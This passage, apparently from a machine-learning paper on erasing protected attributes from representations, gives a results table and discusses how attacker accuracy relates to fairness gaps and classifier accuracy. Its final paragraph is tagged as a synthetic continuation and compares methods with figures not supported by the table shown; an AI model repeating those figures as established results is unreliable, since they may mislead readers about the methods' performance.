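| 75% | 75.3% | 0.103 | 70.4% | 0.235 |
| 65% | 74.8% | 0.092 | 64.1% | 0.092 |
| 55% | 74.5% | 0.091 | 57.8% | 0.092 |

Within one method, less leakage goes with a smaller gap, but only up to a point. Reducing the attacker's accuracy from 65% to 55% did not narrow the gap further in either case. Almost complete erasure lowered the classifier's accuracy by 14.6 points with the strong link, but by less than one point without a link. The small loss without a link fits the fact that erasure need not reduce accuracy when base rates are equal.

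A smaller gap can also come from a classifier that works worse for everyone. At 57.8% accuracy on a task with two labels, the classifier is close to guessing, which would produce no gap. The conditional autoencoder by Simai and colleagues has less of this problem on a similar task with tweets. At a true-positive-rate gap of about 0.04, it reached roughly 70% accuracy, while Obliviator without sentiment labels barely reached 60%.
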